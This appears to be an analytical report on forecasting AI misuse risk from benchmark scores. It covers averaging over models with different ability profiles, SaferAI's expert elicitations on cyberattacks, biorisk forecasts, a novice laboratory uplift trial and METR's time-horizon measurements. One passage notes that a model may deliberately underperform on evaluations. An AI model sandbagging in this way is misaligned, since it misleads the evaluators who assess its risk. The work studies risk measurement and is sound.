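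Suppose that 20 models have the score, ten of each kind. Developers then train another 30 weak models on tasks like those in the benchmark, which raises them to the same score without improving them at the project. Strong models now make up ten out of 50, or 20%, and the average risk for the four-step project falls from 0.332 to

0.2 × 0.656 + 0.8 × 0.008 = 0.138.

A forecaster who kept using 0.332 would overestimate the risk from a randomly chosen model with that score. But the world has not become safer, because the ten strong models are still available, along with 30 weak models that could occasionally succeed. The average risk has fallen only because a model with that score is now less likely to be strong.

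Attackers may also choose their model. If they can pick the best of five models drawn independently from the original half-and-half population, the probability that at least one is strong is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 0.97. Their probability of completing the four-step project rises to about 0.636, close to the 0.656 for a strong model. If only 20% of models are strong, picking the best of five raises the probability of completing the project from 0.138 to 0.444.

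These figures assume that attackers can recognise the best model and that the five are independent. Models from one developer, or versions built on the same base model, may share most of their strengths and weaknesses. If all five were always of the same kind, choosing among them would not help, and the figure would stay at the original 0.332.

Which models to average over depends on what the forecast is for. Someone estimating the harm from a typical misuse attempt should weight each model by how often people would use it for misuse. If 90% of attempts involved strong models, the average would be 0.591, however many weak models existed. Someone forecasting the risk from the next model to reach the score would need to average over future models, which may be trained differently from today's.

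Some proposals build the reference population into a statistical tool. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) suggests using experiments with older models to learn how benchmark scores relate to harmful uplift, which is how much access to a model improves people's ability to do harm. The tool would then estimate a new minor version's uplift from its benchmark scores alone. This would be much faster than a new study with human participants, but the estimate would be an average based on the older models. If heavier training for the benchmarks had since reduced the share of strong models from half to 20%, the tool would still apply the old weights.

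Each expert who judges a hypothetical model has to imagine the population of models that fit its description. Murray and colleagues ask experts to suppose that a certain benchmark task is the hardest one a model can reliably solve, and encourage them to infer the model's broader abilities. This is reasonable, since the task covers only a few skills, but two experts can have quite different models in mind.

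Two groups of cybersecurity experts disagreed in this way in an earlier pilot, reported in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025). They estimated the chance that criminals with access to a model would succeed in one stage of an attack. For the fourth of five increasingly hard benchmark tasks, one group's three final estimates were between 55% and 60%, while the other group's two were both 33%. The higher group thought a model that could solve hard technical puzzles would greatly help criminals with limited skills. The lower group thought that solving the puzzles was weak evidence of how a model would handle messy work with many connected problems, and that few criminals would know how to use the model well.

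These reasons involve both parts of the formula. Whether a model that solves puzzles can also handle messy work affects P(profile | s), the abilities that come with the score, and whether criminals can make good use of a model affects R(profile), the harm that follows from those abilities. A single percentage does not separate the two. The reasons are much more informative than the size of the gap, because the sample was tiny and each group had discussed its answers before finalising them.

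### Is the average the best guess when nothing else is known?

If the score is the only evidence, the average is the right forecast for many purposes. If 1,000 attackers each received a random model from the original population and tried the four-step project once, about 332 would succeed on average. An insurer or a government planning for the total harm would want that figure and would not need to know which models were strong.

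But the reply holds for the correct average, not the shortcut, and only if the forecaster has good grounds for the weights, such as tests of similar models or the usual correlation between the benchmark and related tasks. Equal weights are not neutral, even when the forecaster knows nothing about the models. If the forecaster added a third kind of model with a step rate of 0.6 and gave each kind a weight of one third, the average for four steps would fall from 0.332 to 0.265, although only the number of categories had changed.

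A correct average can still give wrong answers when used in further calculations. Suppose one attacker tries the whole four-step project five times with the same model. Treating each try as an independent 0.332 chance gives a 0.867 probability of at least one success. The correct probability is 0.518, because all five tries depend on the same model's abilities, and a model too weak for the first try is likely to fail the others too. Both methods give the same expected number of successes, 1.66.

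An average is also a poor guide for decisions about individual models. Suppose a regulator restricts models whose risk on the four-step project exceeds 0.2. If 20% of models are strong, the average risk of 0.138 is below the limit, so a rule based on the score alone would allow every model, including the strong ones, whose risk is 0.656.

Forecasters can often find evidence beyond a benchmark score, and it may change their estimates considerably. In 2025, Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI-driven biology, ran a randomised laboratory trial with 153 novices. One group had the internet and the other also had language models. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report that the median forecaster expected 27% of the group with language models to complete three core tasks, but only 5.2% did. When 65 forecasters later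 re-estimated the risk of a large human-caused disease outbreak, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

The trial gave forecasters evidence about something they had previously had to guess, without changing any model's benchmark scores. However, they had also overestimated the novices without language models, forecasting 12% when the actual figure was 6.6%, so part of the error was about people rather than AI. They had also seen one another's forecasts before answering again, which may have contributed to the revisions.

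### Do wide intervals already cover the spread?

Forecasters often give a range as well as a best guess. If the range is for the average risk, it can be very narrow even when the risks of individual models are far apart. In the example, a forecaster could be certain that half the models are strong and half are weak. The average risk would then be exactly 0.332, although no model has a risk near 0.332.

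Murray and colleagues likewise note that their experts' ranges express uncertainty about the average value of a quantity, not the range of values across all cases. They warn that using averages probably underestimates the total risk when rare cases can do extreme damage. The same problem arises when a few models are unusually capable among many with the same score, though the variation they discuss is not specifically between models.

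A range can describe individual models and still give the wrong average if the forecaster combines the steps badly. Suppose 0.3 and 0.9 are equally likely for each of the four steps. Simulations usually draw a random value for each step, multiply the values and repeat this thousands of times. If the program draws each step separately, it will often combine strong steps with weak ones, and the average result will be 0.130, the same as the shortcut. If it draws all four steps together, so that all are 0.9 or all are 0.3, the average will be 0.332. Widening the ranges around 0.6 while still drawing the steps separately would leave the average at 0.130, because the average of a product of independent values is the product of their averages.

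SaferAI's method partly avoids this problem because each simulated case takes all its values from one expert's estimates. If half the experts answered 0.9 at every step and the other half answered 0.3, the simulation would average 0.332, and the disagreement between experts would preserve the connection between steps. But if each expert had already averaged the two kinds of model and answered 0.6, the simulation could not recover the difference between them. The intervals therefore cover the spread across models only when they describe individual models and the calculation keeps each model's strengths together.

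Some errors affect every step at once. Murray and colleagues give the example of testers who fail to draw out a model's full ability, because they made too little effort or the model deliberately underperformed. Every estimate that relied on those tests would be too low, so the errors would not cancel out. A forecaster who gave each step its own independent range would be too confident about the result.

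### Does a strong general factor make the differences small?

If one underlying ability determined how well a model did at every task, a good measure of that ability would leave little to average over. For example, if the single capability in Ho and colleagues' index also determined a model's success at harmful tasks, P(profile | s) would put all its weight on one profile, and the correct average and the shortcut would give the same result.

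The general factor is strong, but one typical benchmark score removes only about a quarter of the spread in an untested ability. How much the remaining spread matters depends on the project. In the table, the step rates of the two kinds of model move closer together while their average stays at 0.6. Each figure is the correct average divided by the shortcut, for projects in which every step must succeed.

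| Step rates of the two kinds | One step | Four steps | Ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 and 0.55 | 1.00 | 1.04 | 1.32 |
| 0.70 and 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.17 | 2.42 |
| 0.90 and 0.30 | 1.00 | 2.56 | 28.83 |

For one step, the difference between models does not affect the average. For four steps and a small gap, the error is only 4%, negligible next to the other uncertainties in a risk forecast. For ten steps, the correct average is more than twice the shortcut's estimate even when the step rates are 0.70 and 0.50. A strong general factor therefore justifies the shortcut well for short projects that depend on commonly tested skills, but less well for long projects.

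The harmful ability may also be only weakly related to the general factor. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* notes that the results that predict biological risk may not predict a jump in cyberattack skill. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026), an audit of evidence about AI progress, argues that tests of dangerous capabilities matter for policy even when their results do not track general benchmark averages. A forecaster who relies on the general factor needs some evidence that performance on the harmful task tracks it.

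### Typical models and named models

A forecast for a typical model estimates the average risk among models with score s, which suits a general rule or an estimate made before the model exists. A forecast for a named model, such as GPT-6 Astra, should use everything known about that system, so the weights become P(profile | s, other evidence). This kind of forecast suits a developer deciding whether to release a model it can test.

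In the original example, a particular model's risk on the four-step project is either 0.656 or 0.008, but 0.332 is still a reasonable forecast for someone who knows only its benchmark score. Testing the model on one step would change that forecast. If it succeeds, the probability that it is strong rises from 50% to 75%, and the forecast for a new four-step project rises to 0.494. If it fails, the probability that it is strong falls to 12.5%, and the forecast falls to 0.089. Running the original benchmark again would leave the forecast at 0.332 if both kinds of model perform equally well on it.

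Using a typical-model forecast to decide which models to test can therefore miss the ones that most need testing. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* proposes reserving human trials for spot checks and for models whose forecast uplift crosses a threshold. In the earlier example, where the regulator's limit is 0.2, no model would trigger a trial, so only a spot check could find the strong ones. Spot checks would need to be frequent or focus on models that show some other sign of unusual ability.

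The distinction also matters when a real model meets a condition that forecasters had treated as hypothetical. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028 at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most participants did not expect this until after 2030, but the institute and its partner SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had already matched such a team by April 2025.

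The 1.5% forecast covered the whole world in 2028, including models released after o3, so it was not an estimate of the risk from o3 alone. The experts also had to imagine what else a model with that test result could do. Since most of them expected the result only after 2030, some may have pictured a system that was better than o3 at planning or at guiding a novice through an experiment. Their figure would then be too high for a world in which o3 was the best model available. But a result that arrives years early can also mean that AI is improving faster than the experts assumed, which would be a reason to raise the forecast for 2028. Working out which adjustment should be larger would require more than the test result. Someone would need to measure o3's other relevant abilities and separately forecast how quickly later models will improve.

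## Forecasts of cyber and biological risk that start from benchmark scores

The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts to judge a hypothetical model from one test result, and SaferAI has done the same for cyberattacks. SaferAI has also published the wording of its questions, many individual answers and the reasons for them, so its studies show unusually clearly how experts guess at abilities that a benchmark does not test.

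### SaferAI's pilot

In the March 2025 pilot, Murray and colleagues imagined a cybercrime group attacking a large American company. They asked about one stage of the attack, creating and using malicious software, and assumed that the group had completed the earlier stages. Professional forecasters had previously estimated that a group without an AI model would have a 25% chance of succeeding at this stage.

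The experts' evidence about the AI model came from Cybench, a benchmark of 40 tasks from security competitions. Each task has a first solve time, which is how long the fastest human team took. Murray and colleagues picked five tasks, with first solve times from seven minutes to five and a half hours. For each one, the experts assumed it was the hardest task a model could solve and estimated the group's chance of success with that model. They also assumed the group could use the model freely, so their estimates leave out any protection from safeguards.

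For each task, the experts had 15 minutes to read about it, answer, discuss and answer again. They held their discussions in two separate groups. Seven stayed to the end, but the researchers excluded two who had misunderstood the question. The table gives the average final answers of the other five for the first four tasks.

| First solve time of the hardest task the model can solve | Group A (three experts) | Group B (two experts) | Gap |
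|---|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% | 25.5% | 2.5 points |
| 42 minutes | 42% | 27.5% | 14 points |
| 123 minutes | 39% | 30% | 9 points |
| 244 minutes | 58% | 33% | 25 points |

The groups nearly agreed about the weakest model because both thought it would hardly improve on the 25% baseline. Estimates for stronger models depended more on what else the model could do, and the groups disagreed about whether skill at puzzles carries over to messy real work. The separate discussions may have widened the gap, since each expert heard only one group's arguments.

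Group A's average estimate was lower for the third task than for the second. A model that can solve the third should also be able to solve the second, so it should help the criminals at least as much. Yet two of the five experts lowered their estimates. One explained that the third task was more tedious than creative, and that solving it did not mean the model could handle other, more useful tasks. These experts seem to have judged how useful the task itself was, although the question was meant to describe a general level of ability.

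The wording also didn't specify whether the model could solve the task every time or only once, or whether it had one attempt or several. Participants asked about both, and Murray and colleagues noticed that some experts had answered with different assumptions. Some participants also felt pushed to raise their estimates at each step because they saw the tasks in order of difficulty.

The five experts in the pilot estimated the chance of success at 30% to 35% with the models of the time, and at 40% to 65% with a model that could solve the hardest tasks. These figures are weak evidence about cybercrime because they come from so few people, who spent only a few minutes on each answer. The experts' disagreement about what success at such puzzles means for real attacks is more informative. Because of it, Murray and colleagues concluded that more puzzles of the same kind would not help, and they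 recommended tests closer to the harm itself, such as uplift studies.

### The later version of the question

In December 2025, Murray and colleagues published a fuller methodology. They use the term "key risk indicator" for any measurement of an AI system that gives indirect evidence about part of a risk calculation. Examples include benchmark scores, uplift studies, incident reports and the results of red-teaming, in which specialists try to make a model behave harmfully.

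The forecasts start from benchmarks because these are cheap and anyone can run them on many models. Uplift studies and red-teaming give more complete evidence, but only about the model tested, and that evidence soon goes out of date. Benchmarks make it possible to forecast risk from models that do not exist yet, but the forecasts then rely on experts to connect the scores to real attacks.

The new question is more precise than the pilot's. "Can solve" now means that the model succeeds more than nine times out of ten on the named task and on every easier one, and usually fails at anything harder. Experts give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies within that range.

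The instruction to infer the model's broader abilities addresses the confusion in the pilot and makes guessing about unobserved abilities an explicit part of the experts' task. But the calculation uses only the experts' numbers and leaves out their written reasons, where the guesses appear.

The method also links each risk factor to one benchmark. If a benchmark has five levels of difficulty, an expert must give five estimates for each factor. Linking the factor to two such benchmarks would require 25 estimates, one for each combination of levels, and three would require 125. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that one benchmark is not enough to measure a complex ability. They plan to look at methods that combine several benchmarks into a measure of an underlying ability, as the Epoch Capabilities Index does.

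### Nine models of cyberattack

A companion study by Murray and colleagues applied the method to nine kinds of attack, from invoice fraud by an amateur to espionage by a powerful state. Each risk model estimates

expected damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

The chance of success is itself the product of the probabilities of several steps. For each factor, the researchers estimated a baseline without AI and then asked how models of different abilities would change it.

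Murray and colleagues considered more than 20 cybersecurity benchmarks and used two, Cybench and BountyBench. BountyBench contains real flaws from programmes that pay outsiders to report security problems. Neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people, although some of the nine attacks begin with a deceptive email. The estimates for those steps therefore depend on a model's skill with software being some guide to its skill at deceiving people. Murray and colleagues name this as a limitation and hope to find better benchmarks.

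### A real model's scores and the easier-tasks assumption

If a model that solves a hard task can also solve all the easier ones, the hardest task it solves is enough to describe its entire record on a benchmark. This assumption makes the experts' job manageable, but an appendix to the cyber study shows that a real model's record can differ greatly from this pattern.

BountyBench has no reliable measure of difficulty, so the researchers used a language model to rank 47 tasks from easiest to hardest, and a cybersecurity expert checked part of the ranking. The best system they knew of, a version of OpenAI's Codex running o3, had solved the tasks ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st. Under the researchers' assumption, a system that could solve the 41st task should also have solved the 40 easier ones.

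The researchers converted this record into a single level by adding up the ranks of the solved tasks:

3 + 5 + 29 + 35 + 41 = 113.

They then added up the ranks, starting from the easiest task. Ranks 1 to 14 total 105, and adding the 15th makes 120, which is more than 113. They therefore treated Codex as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks and nothing harder. It had actually solved only two of those 14, along with three much harder ones.

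Experts who imagine a system that reliably solves 14 easy tasks are imagining different capabilities from those Codex had. It is unclear which would help an attacker more. Occasional success on a hard task could matter a great deal to someone who can try many times, while reliable success on easy tasks is more useful for automation. Murray and colleagues concede that the assumption fails in both directions, since the system cannot solve some easier tasks and can solve some harder ones. This pattern may come partly from a poor ranking, because a task that a language model rates as hard may not be hard for Codex.

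The match was also imprecise in other ways. Codex's results allowed three attempts per task, whereas the experts had to imagine a system that succeeds nine times out of ten, so the conversion overstates Codex's reliability. The experts had also considered only five of the BountyBench tasks, so the researchers had to use whichever of those five ranked closest below 14th. The appendix text ranks this task 13th, but a table ranks it 16th. If the table is right, the task was too hard under the researchers' rule, and they should have used the next easier of the five, which ranked third.

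On Cybench the error probably went the other way. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved about 99% of the tasks with first solve times under 21 minutes, 50% of those between 21 and 90 minutes, and 14% of the longer ones. The researchers treated it as able to solve every task up to a first solve time of 45 minutes. The next task down in the human study had a first solve time of 11 minutes, so the human estimates for "current AI" applied to a model weaker on this benchmark than Sonnet 4.5. A finer set of levels would have reduced this error, but each extra level would have added questions for the experts.

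### What nine experts answered

Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts for the December study, and nine agreed. They worked on one of the nine scenarios, a ransomware attack on a small business, in which criminals steal and lock the victim's data and demand payment. Each expert gave 50 estimates, covering ten risk factors with five benchmark tasks for each. The experts then discussed their answers in an online workshop and made all 50 estimates again.

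The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the benchmark task became harder, while their disagreement about probabilities did not. One explanation is that nobody has seen what criminals would do with a model that can solve the hardest tasks. Another is that a probability cannot exceed 100%. If the baseline is 50%, an expert who expects an enormous effect can at most double it, but could multiply the number of attackers by ten. The experts may therefore have disagreed about the model's abilities even where their probabilities were similar.

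Some of the experts' disagreement was about how criminals behave rather than about AI. On the number of attackers, some argued that the main obstacle for new criminals is gaining the trust of an established group, and that AI does not remove this obstacle. Others expected newcomers to work without such a group. On the number of attempts, some thought AI would save attackers a lot of technical work, while others doubted that attackers would want the extra police attention. Better benchmarks could not settle these points, so the spread in the experts' answers does not measure how much models with the same benchmark score differ in ability.

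Some experts' ranges reflected their uncertainty better than others'. Experts whose best guesses are far from the group's average have some reason to give wider ranges. Murray and colleagues used a rank correlation to measure how closely each expert followed this pattern. The correlations ran from 0.08 to 0.8 and averaged 0.38. This tests only consistency, because the whole group could be wrong. One expert gave the same figure for all five tasks linked to a factor, and another gave a figure three times lower than the baseline, apparently without considering it.

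Estimated risk rose more steeply with task difficulty on BountyBench than on Cybench. BountyBench uses flaws from real software, so the experts may have considered it better evidence about real attacks. The five BountyBench tasks may also have covered a wider range of difficulty, in which case the steeper rise would be weak evidence about which benchmark is more informative. Murray and colleagues call the reasons inconclusive. A fairer comparison would need tasks from the two benchmarks that people find equally hard.

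When the researchers combined all the answers in a simulation, the average total damage with AI was higher than at least three quarters of the simulated results, because a minority of the results were very high. The average therefore depends heavily on a few extreme estimates of the quantities experts disagreed about most.

### Simulated experts

Completing one risk model can take specialists up to a month of part-time work. For the eight scenarios other than ransomware, Murray and colleagues replaced the specialists with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which simulated five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. They checked this method on the ransomware scenario, where they had human answers for comparison.

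The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. The formula multiplies these quantities, so the gaps compound. If the simulated experts' estimates of the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage were each 50% lower, their estimate of the total would be an eighth of the human one. The human experts' actual estimates of the increase in risk were in some cases more than ten times as large as the simulated experts'.

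The methodology paper by Murray and colleagues links part of this gap to the experts' reasons. The simulated experts were much more doubtful than the humans that a model with a perfect Cybench score would be useful to criminals, because Cybench contains only competition puzzles. They made a different assumption about abilities the benchmark does not measure, similar to that of the more cautious group in the pilot. The comparison does not show whether the humans or the simulated experts were closer to the truth.

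The simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the humans did, but this adds little confidence because all five were the same language model with different instructions. Their estimates sometimes fell when the benchmark task became harder, even though they were told that the model being assessed could also solve all the easier tasks. They may have reacted to how relevant the named task was, as some of the pilot's experts did. The nine human experts saw all the tasks together, which may have reminded them to raise their estimates as the tasks got harder.

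For seven of the nine scenarios, the estimates for current AI were higher than the baseline. They were lower for espionage and for ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts gave a reason for this, which was that current AI tools would mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But Murray and colleagues found that part of the fall came from the width of the ranges. For a quantity such as damage, their simulation uses a distribution with the average

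(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6.

Suppose the most likely damage is $100,000, the lowest possible is $50,000 and the highest possible is $1 million. The average is then about $242,000. If a simulated expert lowers only the highest value, to $150,000, the average falls by more than half, to $100,000. The simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetric ranges than the baseline did, so a lower average need not mean that they expected AI to make attacks less harmful.

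### Other limits of the cyber models

The baselines have a little more support than the estimates with AI because they draw on case studies and crime statistics. To see whether a reviewer would catch mistakes, the researchers gave 12 baseline probabilities, three of which they had falsified, to only one expert, who objected to all three. The researchers could not check the estimates with AI in a similar way because no data yet connect a benchmark score to a change in real attacks.

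An AI model might help criminals choose targets or decide what to do next, and Murray and colleagues suggest adding benchmarks that test such planning more specifically. The risk model treats each step of an attack as either a success or a failure, so an AI model that does a step well counts the same as one that barely manages it. A clumsy success early in an attack could make later detection more likely, but the calculation would not include that effect.

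The models also hold defences constant while attackers improve. The researchers justify this by arguing that attackers are likely to adopt AI faster than defenders, but over several years the assumption could lead them to overestimate the damage. They advise readers not to base decisions on the exact numbers, and say that the models are more useful for comparing risks and finding out where experts disagree.

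### Many narrow questions or one direct question

Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher who had reviewed the pilot paper, questioned the whole approach in an online discussion. He would instead show experts a model, tell them everything known about what it can do, and ask how much annual damage they expect. He thought this would give better estimates than asking about one attacker, one step and one benchmark task at a time. He expected the advantage to be clearest when experts know much more about a model than its benchmark scores, and gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview as an example of a model whose possible impact is hard to judge from those scores.

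Jakub Krys, a co-author of the cyber study, replied that the experts in SaferAI's workshops found narrow questions easier to reason about. He also cited older research in which people estimated better when they broke a problem into parts. But he accepted that the benefit might be lost when the parts are put back together, and that nobody had compared the two approaches for this kind of forecast.

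Roger's main objection concerned how the factors interact. If attacks become more profitable, more people will attempt them, and if losses grow, companies will spend more on defence. If AI doubles an attack's chance of success and nothing else changes, expected damage doubles. If the higher profits also double the number of attempts, damage quadruples. If better defences then cancel the improvement in success, damage only doubles. An expert estimating total damage can account for these reactions, at least roughly. SaferAI's formula includes them only if the experts work them into their estimates of the separate factors, and Murray and colleagues acknowledge in their methodology paper that they do not measure how the number of attackers changes with the chance of success.

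Krys agreed that this was a serious weakness but doubted that a direct question would solve it. He said experts already interpret narrow questions differently, and if asked a broad one, they might each imagine a different attack without anyone noticing. Roger answered that agreement on narrow questions can also be misleading. If experts agree about every step but not about the total, they must disagree with the formula that connects the steps, which SaferAI chose.

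SaferAI and Roger are each right about a different use. SaferAI wants to know where risk comes from as well as how large it is, so that defenders can decide which stage of an attack to work on, and a single total would not show them that. Someone deciding whether to release a particular model mostly needs the total, and should use all the evidence about that model, as Roger suggests. Asking experts directly about a real model would still leave guesswork about unobserved abilities, but they could replace some guesses with test results.

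Krys conceded that relying on just two benchmarks was probably the main limitation of the current work. Some experts had complained that the benchmark task had little to do with the step they were estimating. SaferAI plans to add other indicators, such as tests in simulated computer networks, records of what a model did during a test, and reports of real incidents. It also hopes to ask experts both kinds of question and use the direct answers to check the detailed models. A lack of time and the cost of paying experts have so far prevented this.

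### The virology forecasts

The biological forecasts are closer to what Roger proposed, because the experts estimated the final outcome directly. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters with strong records estimated the risk of a large human-caused epidemic in 2028 under various conditions about AI abilities or safeguards. The models in these questions were still hypothetical, so the experts had only the test results given in the questions.

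The best-known condition was that AI would match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* describes the test as 322 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory problems, written with the help of 57 virologists. It tests whether a model can identify what has gone wrong with an experiment, but not whether the model can plan a long project or whether a beginner could follow its advice.

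The Forecasting Research Institute found that several other hypothetical abilities also raised the median expert's estimate from 0.3% to 1.5%. The experts may have thought each ability mattered about equally. Or they may have taken any impressive result as a sign of a generally stronger AI and paid less attention to the specific ability. In that case, the 1.5% would be mostly a forecast about general capability, and the choice of test would hardly matter. We can't tell from the medians alone which explanation is right, and a preference for round numbers may also have contributed.

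If 0.3% is an average over all the ways AI might develop by 2028, the two figures also imply at most a 20% chance that AI matches the team by then. The chance would be 20% if there were no risk without a match, because 20% of 1.5% is 0.3%, and lower if there were some. This is only a rough check, since medians from a group may be less consistent with each other than one person's forecasts would be. The result is consistent with the finding that most participants expected AI to match the team after 2030.

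The term "expert level" can also overstate what the scores support. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%. o3 also outscored 94% of the virologists on question sets matched to each of them, but it still answered more than half of the questions incorrectly. A virologist would recognise some of the bad advice, but a beginner might not, so a model with a given score could help one user much more than another.

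### Starting from uplift

A forecaster can avoid some of this guesswork by starting from a change in what people can do. The methodology paper by Murray and colleagues describes two 2025 reports by researchers at GovAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI. Luca Righetti wrote one on bioterrorism, and he and John Halstead wrote the other on computer worms, which are programs that spread by themselves. Both reports convert hypothetical results from benchmarks and uplift studies into estimates of risk.

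In one hypothetical example, the share of science and engineering undergraduates who could produce a pathogen of a certain complexity rises by ten percentage points with AI's help, and forecasters estimate how much this would increase the chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker. They still have to estimate how many people would want to cause one and how often they would succeed outside a test. But they don't have to guess whether a model with a certain score can teach, plan or correct a user's mistakes, because the ten-point increase already includes the effects of those abilities on the people in the study.

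The weakness of this approach is that someone has to measure the ten points with an uplift study, which takes much longer than a benchmark. The study also measures the effect of particular models on particular people, so results from beginners may not apply to trained biologists. Biologists might gain less because they already know the basics, or more because they can make better use of the advice.

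### The laboratory trial with novices

The Active Site trial, which Hong and colleagues reported in February 2026, directly tested whether novices could carry out molecular biology tasks in a real laboratory. Of the novices who had language models, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet.

These percentages represent very few people. If the 153 participants were split into groups of 77 and 76, four people with language models and five without finished the sequence. By a standard approximation, the true completion rate with language models could be anywhere from about a fifth of the internet group's rate to about 2.8 times that rate. The trial found no benefit for completing the whole sequence, but it was too small to rule out a large one.

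Hong and colleagues also estimated the effect on a typical single task, which uses more of the data. Success was about 1.4 times as likely with a language model, with an uncertainty interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The best estimate is a moderate benefit, but the data are also compatible with no benefit or a slight disadvantage. The two results are consistent. If success became 1.4 times as likely at each of three independent tasks, completing all three would become about 2.7 times as likely, which is just inside the range for the whole sequence.

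The trial also tests the forecasts that Parry and colleagues collected from 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Their median forecasts were that 27% of novices would complete the work with language models and 12% without them. Both were too high, but the ratio between them, about 2.25, is within the trial's wide range. The trial is strong evidence that novices find the work harder than forecasters thought, but weaker evidence about how much language models help.

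For GovAI's example, the difference in percentage points matters more than the ratio. The same approximation gives a range from about nine points worse to six points better with a language model, which excludes a gain of ten points. This comparison is loose, because novices differ from science undergraduates and the trial's tasks differ from producing a dangerous pathogen. But it does suggest that someone who assumed a ten-point gain from the models of the time would have needed evidence other than those models' benchmark scores.

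Although o3 had already outperformed most virologists on written questions, the novices in the trial, who used models from mid-2025, showed no clear gain in laboratory work. They may have lacked something the written test doesn't measure, such as manual skill, the ability to describe a problem to the model, or the judgement to reject a wrong answer. The much stronger models released since then may explain procedures better or identify more of a beginner's mistakes, but measuring how much that helps would require a new trial.

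## What time horizons add, and what they also average over

A model can answer hard written questions well and still fail to finish a job with many steps. METR's time horizon measures the ability to finish such jobs more directly, because it is based on tasks that take skilled people from one second to 30 hours. It is also expressed in minutes or hours instead of a percentage, so a forecaster can compare it with real work. But it is still a single figure for each model, and models with the same horizon can differ in which tasks they complete and how reliably.

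### How METR measures a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, picking the shell script out of four file names, takes a person about three seconds. One of the longest, making a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times faster, takes about eight hours.

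Kwa and colleagues first timed professionals with about five years' experience on average, who made more than 800 attempts at the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times. For example, if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the length is two hours. This excludes failed attempts, which made up almost half of all attempts at tasks longer than a minute. The researchers estimated the lengths of another 21 tasks themselves.

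Each AI model then attempted each task about eight times, using software that let it run commands and see the results. Every attempt counted as a success or a failure. For tasks with graded scores, Kwa and colleagues set a pass mark that represented human performance.

Finally, they fitted a curve to each model's results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t))).

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β is the slope, which determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Both h and β take the values that best match the results, with less weight given to each task in a large group of similar ones. Because the formula uses logarithms, lengthening a task from one minute to two lowers the odds of success by the same factor as lengthening it from one hour to two.

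The task length at which a model succeeds with probability p is

h × ((1 − p)/p)^(1/β),

so the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). If a model has a 50% horizon of two hours and a slope of 1, its 80% horizon is 30 minutes. With a slope of 0.5, its 80% horizon is only seven and a half minutes, although the 50% horizon is the same. In the 2025 data, the 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% ones.

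The hours in a two-hour horizon measure how long the task would take a person, not how long the model works. Models are usually several times faster when they succeed.

### What a horizon adds to a percentage score

A score of 60% means little to someone who doesn't know the tasks. A horizon of one hour is easier to interpret, since Kwa and colleagues describe an hour as roughly the length of the shortest tasks that could be useful projects on their own. Like ADeLe's ability estimates, a horizon also depends less on the mix of easy and hard tasks than a percentage does.

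The longer tasks also provide evidence about sustained work. In a long task, later steps depend on earlier ones, as in debugging a system where each repair reveals another fault. METR does not count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because people could solve them separately. To see why models fail at long tasks, Kwa and colleagues read 31 failed attempts by a version of GPT-4 and 32 by OpenAI's later model o1. GPT-4 kept repeating an action that didn't work in 12 of its attempts, and o1 did so in two. But o1 gave up too early in half of its attempts. A test made of short, separate questions would reveal little about either problem.

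Forecasters can also extrapolate the results. The 50% horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to more than an hour and a half for o3 in 2025, doubling about every 207 days (uncertainty range 166 to 240). Kwa and colleagues trust this trend more than any single model's horizon. If the suite contains unusually easy tasks, every model's horizon will be too long, but the growth rate will change little.

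In January 2026, METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, a larger suite of 228 tasks, and remeasured some of the same models. The table gives 50% horizons in minutes, with uncertainty ranges in brackets.

| Model | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
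| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, mostly because of the new tasks and chance, so a horizon depends in part on the benchmark used to measure it. The doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, while the one since 2019 stayed at about 196 days.

In March, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. The program had penalised steep slopes, which made every curve slightly too flat. This had made the 50% horizon too long for the strongest models and the 80% horizon too short for models in general. The correction reduced recent 50% horizons by up to 20%. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a corrected 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes.

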